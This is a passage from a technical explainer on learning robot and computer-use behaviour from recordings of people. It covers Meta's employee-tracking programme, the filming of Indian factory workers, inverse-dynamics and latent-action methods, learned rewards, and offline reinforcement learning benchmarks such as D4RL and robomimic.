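Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data for no other purpose. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees asked how the company would avoid capturing users' personal details, or their own medical and financial information, given that the approved list included Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work, and he told another employee that they could not opt out on a work laptop. Meta did not run the programme in Europe, where privacy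 law prevents it. In the same week, the company confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements.

More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against MCI, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026). By 2 June, Meta had partly given way. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026), citing The Information, reports that employees could now pause the recording for 30 minutes, and some could request an exemption. The petitioners called this insufficient. The concession would also have changed the data, because people pause a recorder when they are doing something private. An agent trained on the rest would have fewer examples of tax forms and medical claims, which are among the tasks that users might most like to hand over.

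Bosworth had assured staff that the data was "tightly controlled", but in late June a Meta engineer found that people across the company could open it. HR Brew's *Meta’s employee tracking AI tool put on hold after exposing sensitive data* reports that the exposed material included conversations, transcriptions, performance data and one employee's tax and medical records. Meta switched the programme off within hours and said it had no indication of improper access. In mid-September MCI was still suspended but not cancelled. Meta said that participation would be optional if it returned.

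It is unclear whether the recordings were useful. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, drawing on Business Insider, reports that a Meta manager said in July that the company had not trained its latest models on the data. Bosworth told a staff meeting the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta had tried the data only in smaller experiments. The company has not explained what it did with the data, so MCI provides no public evidence of how well an agent learns from such logs.

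### Cameras on factory workers in India

Video of manual work has no record of actions. Collectors usually prefer egocentric video, which comes from a camera on the worker's head, chest or wrist and resembles what a robot would see while doing the job. According to an explainer in The Indian Express, reviewers then go through the footage frame by frame and label hand poses, points of contact and short steps such as "pick screw" and "align panel".

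India has become a major source of this footage. In April 2026, a video of garment workers with cameras strapped to their heads spread widely online. *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, published by the Indian news site Scroll, traced the video to a factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, run by the clothing manufacturer Pearl Global. Workers said that two executives from another firm handed out the cameras, gave them a mango drink and told them to wear the cameras from 10 am to 4 pm for a week. The stated purpose was to find out what they did during their shifts and for how long. The workers said that nobody had asked for their consent. They earned Rs 20,000 to 30,000 a month for twelve-hour shifts, six days a week.

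Egolab, a start-up, describes the people it records as volunteers. When Scroll asked about consent, Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had obtained it "in our own way" and did not elaborate. In its documents, Egolab offers manufacturers a "labour efficiency report" in return for access to their workers. In a sample that Scroll saw, the company named a best and a worst worker and estimated that staff were idle for 2.2 hours a day, spending about a third of that time talking with colleagues. Build AI, an American company that bought Egolab in March, had put 100,000 hours of egocentric video online the previous December.

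The Guardian published a wider investigation, *Indian factory workers told to film themselves for AI robots*, on 24 June 2026. According to a summary by the news site Dagens, the Guardian's reporters examined six factories in five states and found that none of the recorded workers were paid separately for footage that the collectors later sold. Several of the collecting companies said they compensated the factories and obtained permission through management. None of the seven technology firms interviewed said it had sought consent from the workers directly. Dagens also cites records from Scroll as showing that companies used workplace videos for productivity reports, but Scroll's own article describes only a sample report and does not establish that Pearl Global received one.

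Factories gave workers different explanations for the cameras. At one near Delhi, human-resources staff said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would raise everyone's pay. Yadav (2026), in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*, reports that a group of tailors opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and discovered that the devices were also recording their voices. In The Indian Express's *‘I’m working in my own grave’*, a technician in Nagpur said that managers had spoken only of improving operations. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a woman who packs aprons in Karur for $90 a month was wearing a camera for the third time when she first learned its purpose, from the reporter interviewing her.

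Some people are paid for recording. Ravi Shankar, who runs the data company Objectways, told The Indian Express that it pays between Rs 250 and Rs 350 an hour. That is several times what a tailor earns at Pearl Global, where wages work out at roughly Rs 65 to 95 an hour. NPR found that some workers sign up for hourly pay but that many others appear to have no choice and get no explanation. In Bengaluru, the staffing company Instawork pays market vendors to wear cameras while they serve customers (Kava, 2026, *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*). Shankar calls the fear of replacement a real concern, but he argues that robots could take over work that people don't want. He also told NPR that he expects robots to cost more than human labour in India.

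How companies collect this footage affects what a learner can infer from it. One worker told the Guardian that conversation on her sewing line grew quieter after the cameras arrived, and that people became more conscious of pauses and mistakes. At Pearl Global, one worker complained of being unable to speak to a spouse while wearing the device, and sometimes switched it off. People who think a camera is measuring their productivity are likely to hurry and hide their shortcuts, so a learner that treats the recordings as ordinary work may wrongly infer that tailors dislike resting.

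Some of the footage that companies sell under the same name is staged. In its offices in Karur, Objectways has a mock three-bedroom home where employees chop onions and fold towels for the camera. NPR also watched young men there use hand-held robot claws to screw bottle lids on and off, a task they repeat about a hundred times. These workers are performing tasks so that a machine can learn them, so a learner should treat the footage as demonstrations.

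### Recovering the missing actions

To copy behaviour from video, a robot or program needs to know which action took the person from one frame to the next. One solution is an inverse-dynamics model, which looks at the frames before and after a moment and predicts the action in between. OpenAI's researchers demonstrated this on a large scale with the building game Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining*, proceeded as follows:

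1. They paid contractors to play the game while software logged every key press and mouse movement. This produced about 2,000 hours of video with actions.
2. They trained the inverse-dynamics model to predict the logged actions from the video.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered it to about 70,000 hours of suitable play.
4. They used the model to label those hours with its best guess at the player's actions.
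5. They trained a policy to predict the labels from past frames alone, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

The second step needs far less data than the last because the inverse-dynamics model can use later frames to infer an action. If a block of wood is there in one frame and gone shortly afterwards, the player must have been holding down the button for chopping. The policy has to predict that button press before the block disappears, so it must learn something about what players tend to do. Baker and colleagues found that the policy improved quickly as they increased the contractors' data to about 100 hours, and hardly at all after that.

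The resulting policy could chop down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 50 seconds. The researchers then trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a reward they wrote themselves that gave points for each item needed to make a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute episodes, while an agent that started the same training from scratch achieved almost nothing. The agent had learned how people play from the 70,000 hours of video, but OpenAI chose its goal.

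A log such as Meta's could serve as the labelled set for computer use. Engineers could train an inverse-dynamics model on recordings that have both screen images and keystrokes, then use it to infer the actions in the many instructional videos that show only the screen. The images would have to be frequent enough to show what each action changed.

Manual work involves no key presses to recover, and the person's body differs from the robot's, so engineers track the hand and translate its movement into movement the robot can make, a process called *retargeting*. A vision model first estimates the three-dimensional positions of the wrist and finger joints in each frame. Because the camera moves with the wearer's head, software must then separate the hand's movement from the head's. If the robot has a two-fingered gripper, the rest is fairly easy. The gripper follows the wrist's path, and the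 distance between thumb and forefinger sets how far it opens.

A robot hand with several fingers needs an optimisation in every frame. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnyTeleop*, a system for controlling robots by hand movements, choose the joint angles that minimise

cost = Σ ‖k × hᵢ − rᵢ(q)‖² + λ‖q − q_previous‖²

Here hᵢ is an arrow between two points on the person's hand, such as from wrist to fingertip, and rᵢ(q) is the matching arrow on the robot's hand when its joints are at angles q. The number k corrects for the difference in size. If the robot's hand is one and a half times as large as the person's, a fingertip 10 centimetres from the wrist on the person's hand should be 15 centimetres from the wrist on the robot's. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises sudden jumps between frames.

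Retargeting recovers where the hand went but not how hard it pressed. Objectways' staff told NPR, for example, that many Indian households use steel plates, which a robot can grip too hard or drop without harm, but the same grip would shatter a ceramic plate. The hand's path could be identical for both plates. A head camera also loses sight of the fingers when they are behind a cloth or tool. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that developers now also ask for wrist cameras, partly to see exactly when a hand touches an object.

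A third approach starts without predefined actions. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) train two networks together. The first takes two successive frames and compresses the difference into a short code, called a *latent action*. The second takes the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. The code is too short to contain the whole picture, so training favours codes that describe what changed, which in a video game is mostly the result of the player's action. A policy can learn to predict these codes from video, and a small amount of labelled data or practice then connects each code to a real button.

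In video from a factory floor, many changes between frames are unrelated to the work. A colleague walks past, or the picture shifts because the worker looks up. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated robots with moving backgrounds and found that it struggled to separate the action from the background. The method is meant to avoid the need for action labels, but supplying the true actions for as little as 2.5 per cent of the data during the first stage of training improved final performance about fourfold on average.

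### Learning a reward from video alone

All three approaches recover actions, but training a policy to copy them does not produce a reward. A learner can instead fit a reward to video without recovering actions, if it assumes something about what the person was trying to achieve. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the last frame of a clip shows the goal and that the person was heading towards it.

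Ma and colleagues trained a network on everyday first-person video from Ego4D, a public collection. The network turns each image into a list of numbers that serves as a position in space. Training assigns a penalty of 1 to every step before the goal and arranges the positions so that the distance from any frame to the final frame estimates the total penalty still to come. Ma and colleagues derived a version of this calculation that doesn't use the actions, so the network needs only the images and their order.

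To use the network on a robot, an engineer supplies a picture of the finished task, such as a closed drawer. The reward for a step is the reduction in distance to that picture:

reward = distance before the step − distance after it

If the distance starts at 10 and then goes to 6, 7 and 2, the three steps earn 4, −1 and 5, for a total of 8. These rewards help the robot by giving it a signal at every step instead of only when the drawer is shut. The intermediate distances cancel, so without discounting the total depends only on the first and last images. A robot can therefore knock a cup over on the way without reducing its total reward, provided that the cup is out of sight or upright again in the last image.

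Ma and colleagues tested the reward on four tasks with a real robot arm. People first recorded as few as 20 runs of a task on the robot itself, including its actions. One policy copied these runs. Another used the same image network but gave more weight to the actions the learned reward scored highly.

| Task | Success when copying all actions equally | Success when weighting actions by the learned reward |
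|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place a toy melon | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten attempts, so a difference of 10 or 20 points would mean little, but the gaps here are larger. These gaps are good evidence that a reward learned from videos of people's everyday activity can help a robot that never appeared in them. The robot still needed some demonstrations of its own, and a person had to supply a picture of the goal.

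The assumption about the last frame suits short clips that end when a task ends. The cameras that the tailors opened near Delhi recorded in three-minute clips, so the last frame shows whatever was in front of the tailor when the time ran out. Someone would first have to find where each task ended, which is one reason labelling footage takes so much work. Repetition also makes the goal hard to identify. If a person at Objectways screws a bottle lid on and off a hundred times, the closed bottle is the goal of half the movements and the starting point of the rest.

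### What the recordings leave open

Finding where a task ends doesn't always reveal its purpose. A tailor who finishes a collar may be aiming at a neat collar, at the day's quota, or at keeping her job. All three aims explain the same stitches, but they would lead her to act differently if the thread started to fray ten minutes before the end of her shift. Factory sewing is also weak evidence of what the tailor herself values. Other people choose the design and set the pace, so a reward fitted to her work may describe her employer's wishes better than her own.

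The recording also doesn't show which alternatives the person rejected, and the choice model from the first section requires that information. If an employee at Meta keeps opening a slow menu instead of using a keyboard shortcut, a learner may infer that she likes menus. But she may never have heard of the shortcut, and then her choices reveal no preference between the two, as with the courier and the fenced lawn.

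Workplace rules have the same effect. If a supervisor insists that tailors attach the collar before the sleeves, every recording from that factory will show this order, and the learner may assign a value to it. More recordings from the same factory would make the learner more confident in this mistake, but recordings from a factory with a different rule would reveal it. Habits are harder to detect because people keep them when they change workplaces.

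People also act on information that the equipment doesn't capture. A machine technician feels the tension in a thread, and a driver hears a siren before the ambulance appears on any camera. The learner can only link the action to something in the recording, so it may link it to a visible detail that happened to occur at the same time.

A related problem is that more complete recordings can make a policy worse at a task even though they improve its predictions of the recorded behavior. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. But when the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is out of view,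 the policy has to learn from the road.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. The policies predicted the recorded actions well but performed poorly when run. Computer logs and driving logs contain many such cues, because people usually continue what they were just doing. A policy can predict most mouse movements by continuing the previous one, but this doesn't help it choose where to move the mouse.

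De Haan and colleagues propose training a policy that can work with different subsets of the available information. They then find out which subset holds the real causes by running the policy and observing the reward, or by asking the expert what to do in a few selected states. Neither test is possible with only a collection of finished recordings. Their experiments concern policies that copy actions, but a learned reward can contain the same kind of error. For example, a reward model might assign reward to the brake light itself.

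### What natural behaviour and scale are worth

Despite these limits, ordinary recordings include behaviour that people rarely demonstrate on request. Teachers tend to demonstrate a task without mistakes, while people at work also drop screws or jam a loom and free it again. A robot will need to know how to recover from its own mishaps. This advantage depends on people behaving naturally, and the factory reports suggest that they do so less when a camera's purpose is kept secret. Workers who know why a company wants the footage, and who trust its promise to ignore their breaks, have less reason to perform for the camera. Asking for consent may therefore improve the data, although it also lets people withdraw the parts they consider private.

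The strongest argument for recordings of ordinary activity is probably their variety. A laboratory may have one kitchen, while workers and householders supply thousands, with different tools, lighting and plates. Shawn Shen, who heads the video company Memories.ai, told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens provide useful variation even though the task is the same. Variety helps reward learning even more, because watching people under different rules and with different equipment helps to separate their preferences from the constraints of their surroundings, in line with the theoretical results on observing one person in several environments. But the footage must come with some record of those differences, such as which factory requires collars first, or a learner can't distinguish that rule from a worker's preference.

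Companies report that the volume of footage is growing fast. Memories.ai says that its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial. The investment firm Stellaris estimates that robotics laboratories will need between 100 million and 1 billion hours over the next two to three years, according to The Indian Express. The 100,000 hours that Build AI released are a thousandth of the lower figure. This much footage is useful for training models to predict how hands, cloth and tools move, because every hour contains examples of that, whatever the worker had in mind. It is less useful for inferring a reward, where a few hundred labelled goals or explained choices may answer a question that a million hours of unexplained footage do not.

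Developers therefore tend to combine sources. Shao reports that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has tested human video together with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot and so records actions that its body can perform. A later section compares the two in matched tests. Rick Zhuang of the chip company Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao that human video is most useful alongside robot demonstrations and simulation.

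## What does a fixed dataset settle before learning begins?

Whatever its sources, a dataset becomes offline once the laboratory stops collecting. People can still rank or compare the stored trajectories, but they can't go back and see what would have happened if the robot had turned left. The people who assembled the dataset have already decided much of what a learner can find in it by choosing the tasks and contributors, setting rules for when a recording ends, and keeping or deleting the failures.

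### Assembling a dataset

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, introduced robomimic, a public collection of robot-arm recordings. It covers five simulated and three real tasks, from lifting a small cube to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it. People teleoperated the arms while software recorded the positions of the arm and gripper, the camera images and the exact positions of the objects. One experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations of each simulated task. For most of these tasks, six operators of varying skill also gave 50 each.

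For two simulated tasks, the researchers added recordings of artificial agents. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, saved copies of it as it improved, and recorded 300 runs by each copy. They left out the other tasks because the agent could not learn them.

They also built a dataset that deliberately pairs one successful human run with one failed run for each starting position. A method that uses the success labels should be able to learn what to avoid, but the two standard offline reinforcement learning methods succeeded only 45 and 6 per cent of the time. Behaviour cloning, which copied good and bad runs alike, succeeded 64 per cent of the time. Including failures therefore helps only if the learning method can learn from them.

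D4RL, a public collection that researchers often use to compare offline algorithms, takes a different approach. In its best-known datasets, artificial agents control simulated bodies, such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Each body has several datasets:

- *random*, from an agent that acts at random
- *medium*, from a partly trained agent
- *expert*, from a fully trained agent
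- *medium-replay*, from many versions of an agent during its training
- *medium-expert*, a mixture of medium and expert runs.

Some offline datasets contain no human behaviour, and a formula supplies the reward for every step. Researchers testing reward learning therefore hide the rewards and try to recover them from rankings or comparisons.

The rules for ending a recording also differ. A Hopper run stops when the robot falls, while every HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps. This difference later mattered for interpreting tests of reward learning.

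### One skilled operator or six of mixed skill

Mandlekar and colleagues compared policies trained on the skilled operator's 200 demonstrations with policies trained on the mixed group's 300. The table gives success rates for ordinary behaviour cloning, which takes only the current state as input, and for a version with memory of recent states.

| Simulated task | Cloning, one operator | Cloning, six operators | Cloning with memory, one operator | Cloning with memory, six operators |
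|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can to a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

On the harder tasks, 200 consistent demonstrations were more useful than 300 mixed ones. Giving the policy memory reduced the loss considerably on the nut task. Mandlekar and colleagues note that people's actions depend on their past actions and the control device as well as on what is in front of them. A policy with memory may also be able to identify which operator's style it is following.

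Adding the unskilled operators' demonstrations sometimes helped. On the nut task, the policy with memory succeeded 66 per cent of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations by the two best operators, and 73 per cent when the researchers added 100 by the two worst. The same addition reduced the success rate of ordinary cloning from 59 to 47 per cent.

These figures are averages over three training runs, and each run is scored at its best point, which inflates every method's results. None of the methods learned a reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether the clumsy demonstrations would be more useful for reward learning than they were here. They might be, because T-REX needs demonstrations of different quality to rank, and the operators' skill levels would provide a rough ranking without extra work.

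Offline reinforcement learning did much worse on human data than on agents' data. Trained on agents' cube-lifting runs, the offline method BCQ succeeded 91 per cent of the time and plain behavioural cloning 65 per cent. On the nut task, with data from six human operators, BCQ succeeded 14 per cent of the time and cloning 53 per cent. An algorithm that does well on D4RL's recordings of agents may therefore do poorly on data from people.

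### Coverage and the reward beyond it

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the states and actions the trained agent will encounter. The reward model has to extrapolate to any that are missing.

Suppose a delivery robot has stored trips along one street at 10, 15 and 20 kilometres an hour, and a resident ranks the faster trips higher. A reward equal to the speed fits this ranking. It also gives a trip at 40 kilometres an hour a score of 40, although such a trip would horrify the resident. No stored trip contradicts that score, so an agent trained to maximise this reward will go as fast as its motor allows.

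Offline reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty even when the reward is right. It usually trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward will follow each action. The predictions may be far too high for actions that nobody recorded. An offline agent can't try those actions and discover the mistake, as an agent that learns by trial and error would.

Most offline algorithms therefore use some form of *pessimism*, which means that they mark down actions that might lead outside the data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways to do this. An algorithm can penalise a policy for departing from the recorded actions, subtract a penalty for rarely recorded ones, or lower the predicted values directly. For the delivery robot, the simplest version chooses the speed v that maximises

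λ × v − average of (v − recorded speed)²

The first term is the learned reward multiplied by a weight λ, and the second grows as the robot departs from the recorded speeds. The best speed is 15 + λ/2. With a weight of 1 the robot drives at 15.5 kilometres an hour, and with a weight of 10 it drives at 20, the fastest speed the resident has approved. With a weight of 50, it is back at 40. Pessimism leaves the error in the learned reward, which is still higher at 40 than at any recorded speed. It makes the agent less likely to act on that error, by an amount that depends on a weight someone has to choose.

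The data need to include only the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Li and colleagues assume that the data include these, as is usual in this field. If nobody recorded them, fitting the reward more carefully won't help a pessimistic agent find them.

### Ranking a few runs and labelling the rest

*TROFI* combines T-REX with this kind of guard, and the whole procedure works on stored data:

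1. Start with a dataset of trajectories that has no rewards, draw some of them, and rank these from best to worst.
2. Fit a reward model to the ranked trajectories with the T-REX loss.
3. Use the model to assign a reward to every step in the dataset, including the steps of runs that nobody ranked.
4. Train a value function on these rewards, together with a policy that maximises the average of λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

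In the last step, s is a recorded state, a is the action recorded there, and π(s) is the action the policy would take. Q(s, π(s)) is the value function's prediction of the reward to come. The squared term works as it did for the delivery robot. The algorithm sets λ according to the average size of Q, so the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

The tests used 12 D4RL datasets, and the table adds up the scores across all of them. An expert scores roughly 100 on each.

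| Training method | Total score |
|---|---|
| TROFI's learned reward | 1,017 |
| True reward | 992 |
| Reward learned by ORIL | 806 |
| Behaviour cloning, no reward | 583 |
| The same constant reward at every step | 436 |
| Random rewards | 300 |

ORIL, an earlier method, trains a network to distinguish expert runs from other runs and uses the network's output as the reward. Unlike TROFI, it needs expert runs, and it did badly on some datasets whose runs were already expert-level, because there was little difference to detect.

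The method is meant for human rankings, but here a program ranked the runs by their true scores. The researchers tried ranking 100, 50, 10 or 5 per cent of the runs, and the headline total uses the best-scoring share for each dataset. With the same share for all 12 datasets, the published scores add up to between 960 and 987, slightly below the result with the true reward. That is still impressive, since 5 per cent of one Hopper dataset is only ten runs. When the researchers moved a fifth of the ranked runs to random positions, the score on one HalfCheetah dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

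On some datasets, the learned reward still produced a better agent than the true one. The researchers' explanation is that the learned reward's value function was easier to fit. They also improved a HalfCheetah agent by applying a linear transformation, such as rescaling, to the true reward. Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, so part of an agent's score depends on how well the reward suits the training algorithm.

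The training algorithm can also fail regardless of which reward it uses. On another 12 datasets, in which a simulated robot hand does tasks such as hammering a nail, TROFI scored a total of 128 and training with the true reward scored 124, while behaviour cloning scored 707. We therefore can't judge the quality of the learned reward from these scores.

### Asking people about stored runs

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use comparisons instead of rankings. Like Christiano and colleagues, they select pairs of fragments by how much several reward models disagree about them, but their method, OPRL, takes the pairs only from stored data. If a share p of the models prefers the first fragment, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is largest when the models split evenly. Each answer adds a label without changing the trajectories.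 An offline algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

Shin and colleagues mostly had a program answer the comparisons according to the true reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained with the true reward scores 100, 15 or fewer comparisons were enough to score 94 and 86 in two maze tasks. With randomly chosen pairs, the scores were 78 and 72. Random pairs did better in a traffic task, and Christiano and colleagues had found a similar result in some of their experiments.

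The policies could do things that no stored run contained. In an open maze, the data showed a ball moving between random points. One of the researchers compared fragments by whether the ball was circling anticlockwise, and the resulting policy joined pieces of many runs to circle the maze indefinitely, although no recording contained a full circuit. In another test, the dataset held 1,000 runs of a cart moving at random with a pole attached. The pole was upright for 23 of the 200 steps in an average recording, but for 111 steps under the trained policy. So a dataset can support a new behaviour if it covers the individual steps.

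In a pilot study, six people also compared stored fragments from two mazes. All six successfully taught the circling behaviour. In the maze with a fixed destination, the best version of OPRL scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling everyone's answers gave better results than most individuals' answers. Shin and colleagues suspect this was because each person had labelled only 100 randomly chosen pairs, which left the method few to select from.

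### When a reward of zero works just as well

Shin and colleagues chose their test tasks carefully because many of D4RL's datasets turned out to be useless for testing reward learning. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average, and trained agents as usual. On the medium HalfCheetah data, the agent scored 4,096 with the true rewards, 3,984 with the average and 3,898 with zeros. In the medium-sized maze, by contrast, the scores were 134.6, 30.5 and 34.5. The maze data record trips to many destinations, so an agent without a reward cannot learn which one matters.

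This is partly because, with a reward of zero, the algorithm that Shin and colleagues used becomes behaviour cloning, which is enough if the recordings come from an expert. But Li and colleagues found that agents with useless rewards can do much better than the recordings. They trained about 16,000 agents, some with rewards of zero, some with random rewards and some with the true reward multiplied by −1. The table shows results for ATAC, an offline algorithm, on the same scale, where an expert scores roughly 100.

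| Dataset | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 67.9 |

On the medium Hopper data, an agent rewarded for doing badly outperformed one rewarded for doing well. The delivery robot example suggests why. With a weight of 1, the robot drives at 15.5 kilometres an hour under the learned reward, 15 under a reward of zero and 14.5 under the negated reward. When pessimism is strong, the data determine most of the behaviour.

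This accounts for agents that match the recordings but not for agents that surpass them. Li and colleagues use a small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal, to illustrate how an agent can do better. Recordings ended when the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything missing from the data as the worst case, including whatever follows the end of a recording. Regardless of the reward, it therefore favours the paths along which the data continue for longest, and these lead to the key. Behaviour cloning fails on the same grid because it doesn't take into account where the recordings end.

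Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so the longest ones show a robot that stays upright and hops forward. In the medium dataset, a run's score is almost proportional to its length. ATAC agents trained with zero reward stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, while the recorded runs averaged 457. HalfCheetah runs all have the same length, so length can't show which runs are better, and agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than agents that copied the data. Wider coverage makes the quality of the reward matter more. The medium-replay Hopper data are more varied and contain several ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so the agent needs the reward to choose between them.

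Training with the wrong rewards still got some help from the true one. Li and colleagues used the true reward to score trial runs, then used those scores to tune each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for every dataset and reward. The effect also depends on the algorithm. The score of CQL, another offline method, fell from 81.4 to 2.0 on one walking dataset when zeros replaced the true rewards. In the tests of TROFI, training with a constant reward scored 36.5 on the medium Hopper data, compared with 59.3 for the true reward.

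A good policy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the right reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training an agent on wrong rewards and comparing the results. By that standard, TROFI's D4RL total is informative, since a constant reward scored less than half as much. Its result in a three-dimensional video game is uninformative, because behaviour cloning scored 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1, nearly as high as the learned reward at 34.5 and the true reward at 34.4. The researchers take the closeness of the learned and true reward scores as a sign that rankings can replace a hand-written reward.

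Pessimism can also preserve a fault in the data. If no stored delivery enters a poor neighbourhood, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will stay out of it, even with a reward that values every customer equally. Someone would have to add the missing deliveries to the dataset. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling a dataset with a different reward will not easily remove social biases of this kind.

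### What people gain by fixing the data first

An agent that learns from an offline dataset doesn't have to act during the early stages of training, when it would make its worst mistakes, so no half-trained robot needs to swing its arm near a person. However, somebody still has to choose which version of the policy to use, and the data are a poor guide. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a policy's success could change sharply from one stage of training to the next. The final version and the version that best predicted held-back demonstrations both did worse than the version that performed best in trial runs. Such trials are easy to run in simulation, but on a real robot they bring back some of the risk.

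A fixed dataset also makes comparisons repeatable. Mandlekar and colleagues ran six algorithms on identical demonstrations, so none of the differences in results arose because an operator performed better for one algorithm than for another. Other laboratories can download the same files to check the results or use the data for new purposes. Shin and colleagues, for example, trained policies to trace a "Z" or stay near the top of a maze, using data that had not been collected for either task.

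People can inspect and edit the data before any agent learns from them. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets, with each step labelled for safety violations. They deleted every step with a violation and trained ATAC on the rest. The agents stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks and overall performed comparably to algorithms designed for safety. The agents failed badly on the four tasks that involved driving in circles, where those algorithms also struggled.

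It is harder to notice what a dataset lacks. Daqian Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of an airline's sales records. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner that doesn't know the dates may conclude that raising prices increases sales. One remedy is to find something that affects price but not demand, such as the cost of fuel, and look only at the price changes it causes. This works on old records if somebody kept the fuel costs or can still look them up.

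## What do people show when they demonstrate live?

In a live demonstration, a person performs a task because a learner needs to see it. If a dataset contains no left turns, for example, a laboratory can ask someone to drive the robot left. Two people asked for the same demonstration may still produce very different data, because the equipment limits what they can do and notice, and because people have their own ideas about how to teach.

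### What each interface records

| Way of demonstrating | What the record holds | What the demonstrator feels and sees | Errors that the interface tends to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a robot arm by hand | Joint angles, gripper position, images | Feels the arm and its contact with objects; sees the scene directly | The person's hands appear in the images, and their push mixes with the forces at the joints |
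| Teleoperation by keyboard or joystick | Commands, joint angles, images | Usually feels nothing of the contact; watches from a distance or on a screen | Jerky paths, misjudged depth, pauses |
| Teleoperation in virtual reality | As above, with commands taken from tracked hands | Usually feels nothing of the contact; sees the scene through a headset | Lost tracking, postures near the limits of the robot's joints |
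| Handheld gripper with sensors | The gripper's path and opening, images, sometimes touch and force | Feels contact through the tool; sees the scene directly | Paths that the robot's arm cannot follow, stray forces from the hand |
| Writing a model answer | The finished text | Sees the prompt and the draft, and can look things up | No trace of discarded drafts or of the sources consulted |

People can make large errors even on simple tasks. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025), participants used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube past an obstacle. Even in the group that did better, the median person failed five times while producing ten successful demonstrations, and many participants complained about the joystick.

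Successful demonstrations can still contain errors. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who used a headset to make a humanoid robot pass an object from one hand to the other. The handover worked, but the robot's arms were almost fully extended, close to their joint limits. The outcome looked fine on video, and the problem was visible only in the joint readings.

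The reward-rational choice model allows for mistakes through β, but under the model, people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. Mistakes caused by an interface don't follow this pattern. If a joystick makes diagonal movement awkward, every operator will move sideways and then forwards, and a learner that treats diagonal movement as available may infer that people dislike it.

### Recording how hard a person presses

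People handle steel and ceramic plates with different grip force, which the path of the hand doesn't show. In *OmniUMI*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a handheld gripper that records this force. The person carries the device to the object and uses it like a tool, so nobody needs a robot arm during collection. The device also records colour and depth images, its own path, the forces between the tool and whatever it touches, and the deformation of touch sensors in its fingers.

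It estimates grip force from the current in the gripper's motor:

grip force ≈ k × i ÷ r

Here i is the current, k is the turning force the motor produces per ampere, and r is the effective radius of the gearing. If k is 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and r is 2 centimetres, a current of 2 amperes produces a grip force of about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

The person controls this gripper by moving a smaller one, which the motor-driven gripper copies. A second motor pushes back against the person's fingers when the object resists, so they can adjust their grip by feel. Using a motor instead of a mechanical trigger also keeps the force readings cleaner, because pulling a trigger disturbs the force sensor. Gravity disturbs the sensor too. When Luo and colleagues held the device still in different positions, the readings varied by up to 6.7 newtons before software subtracted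 the weight of the tool.

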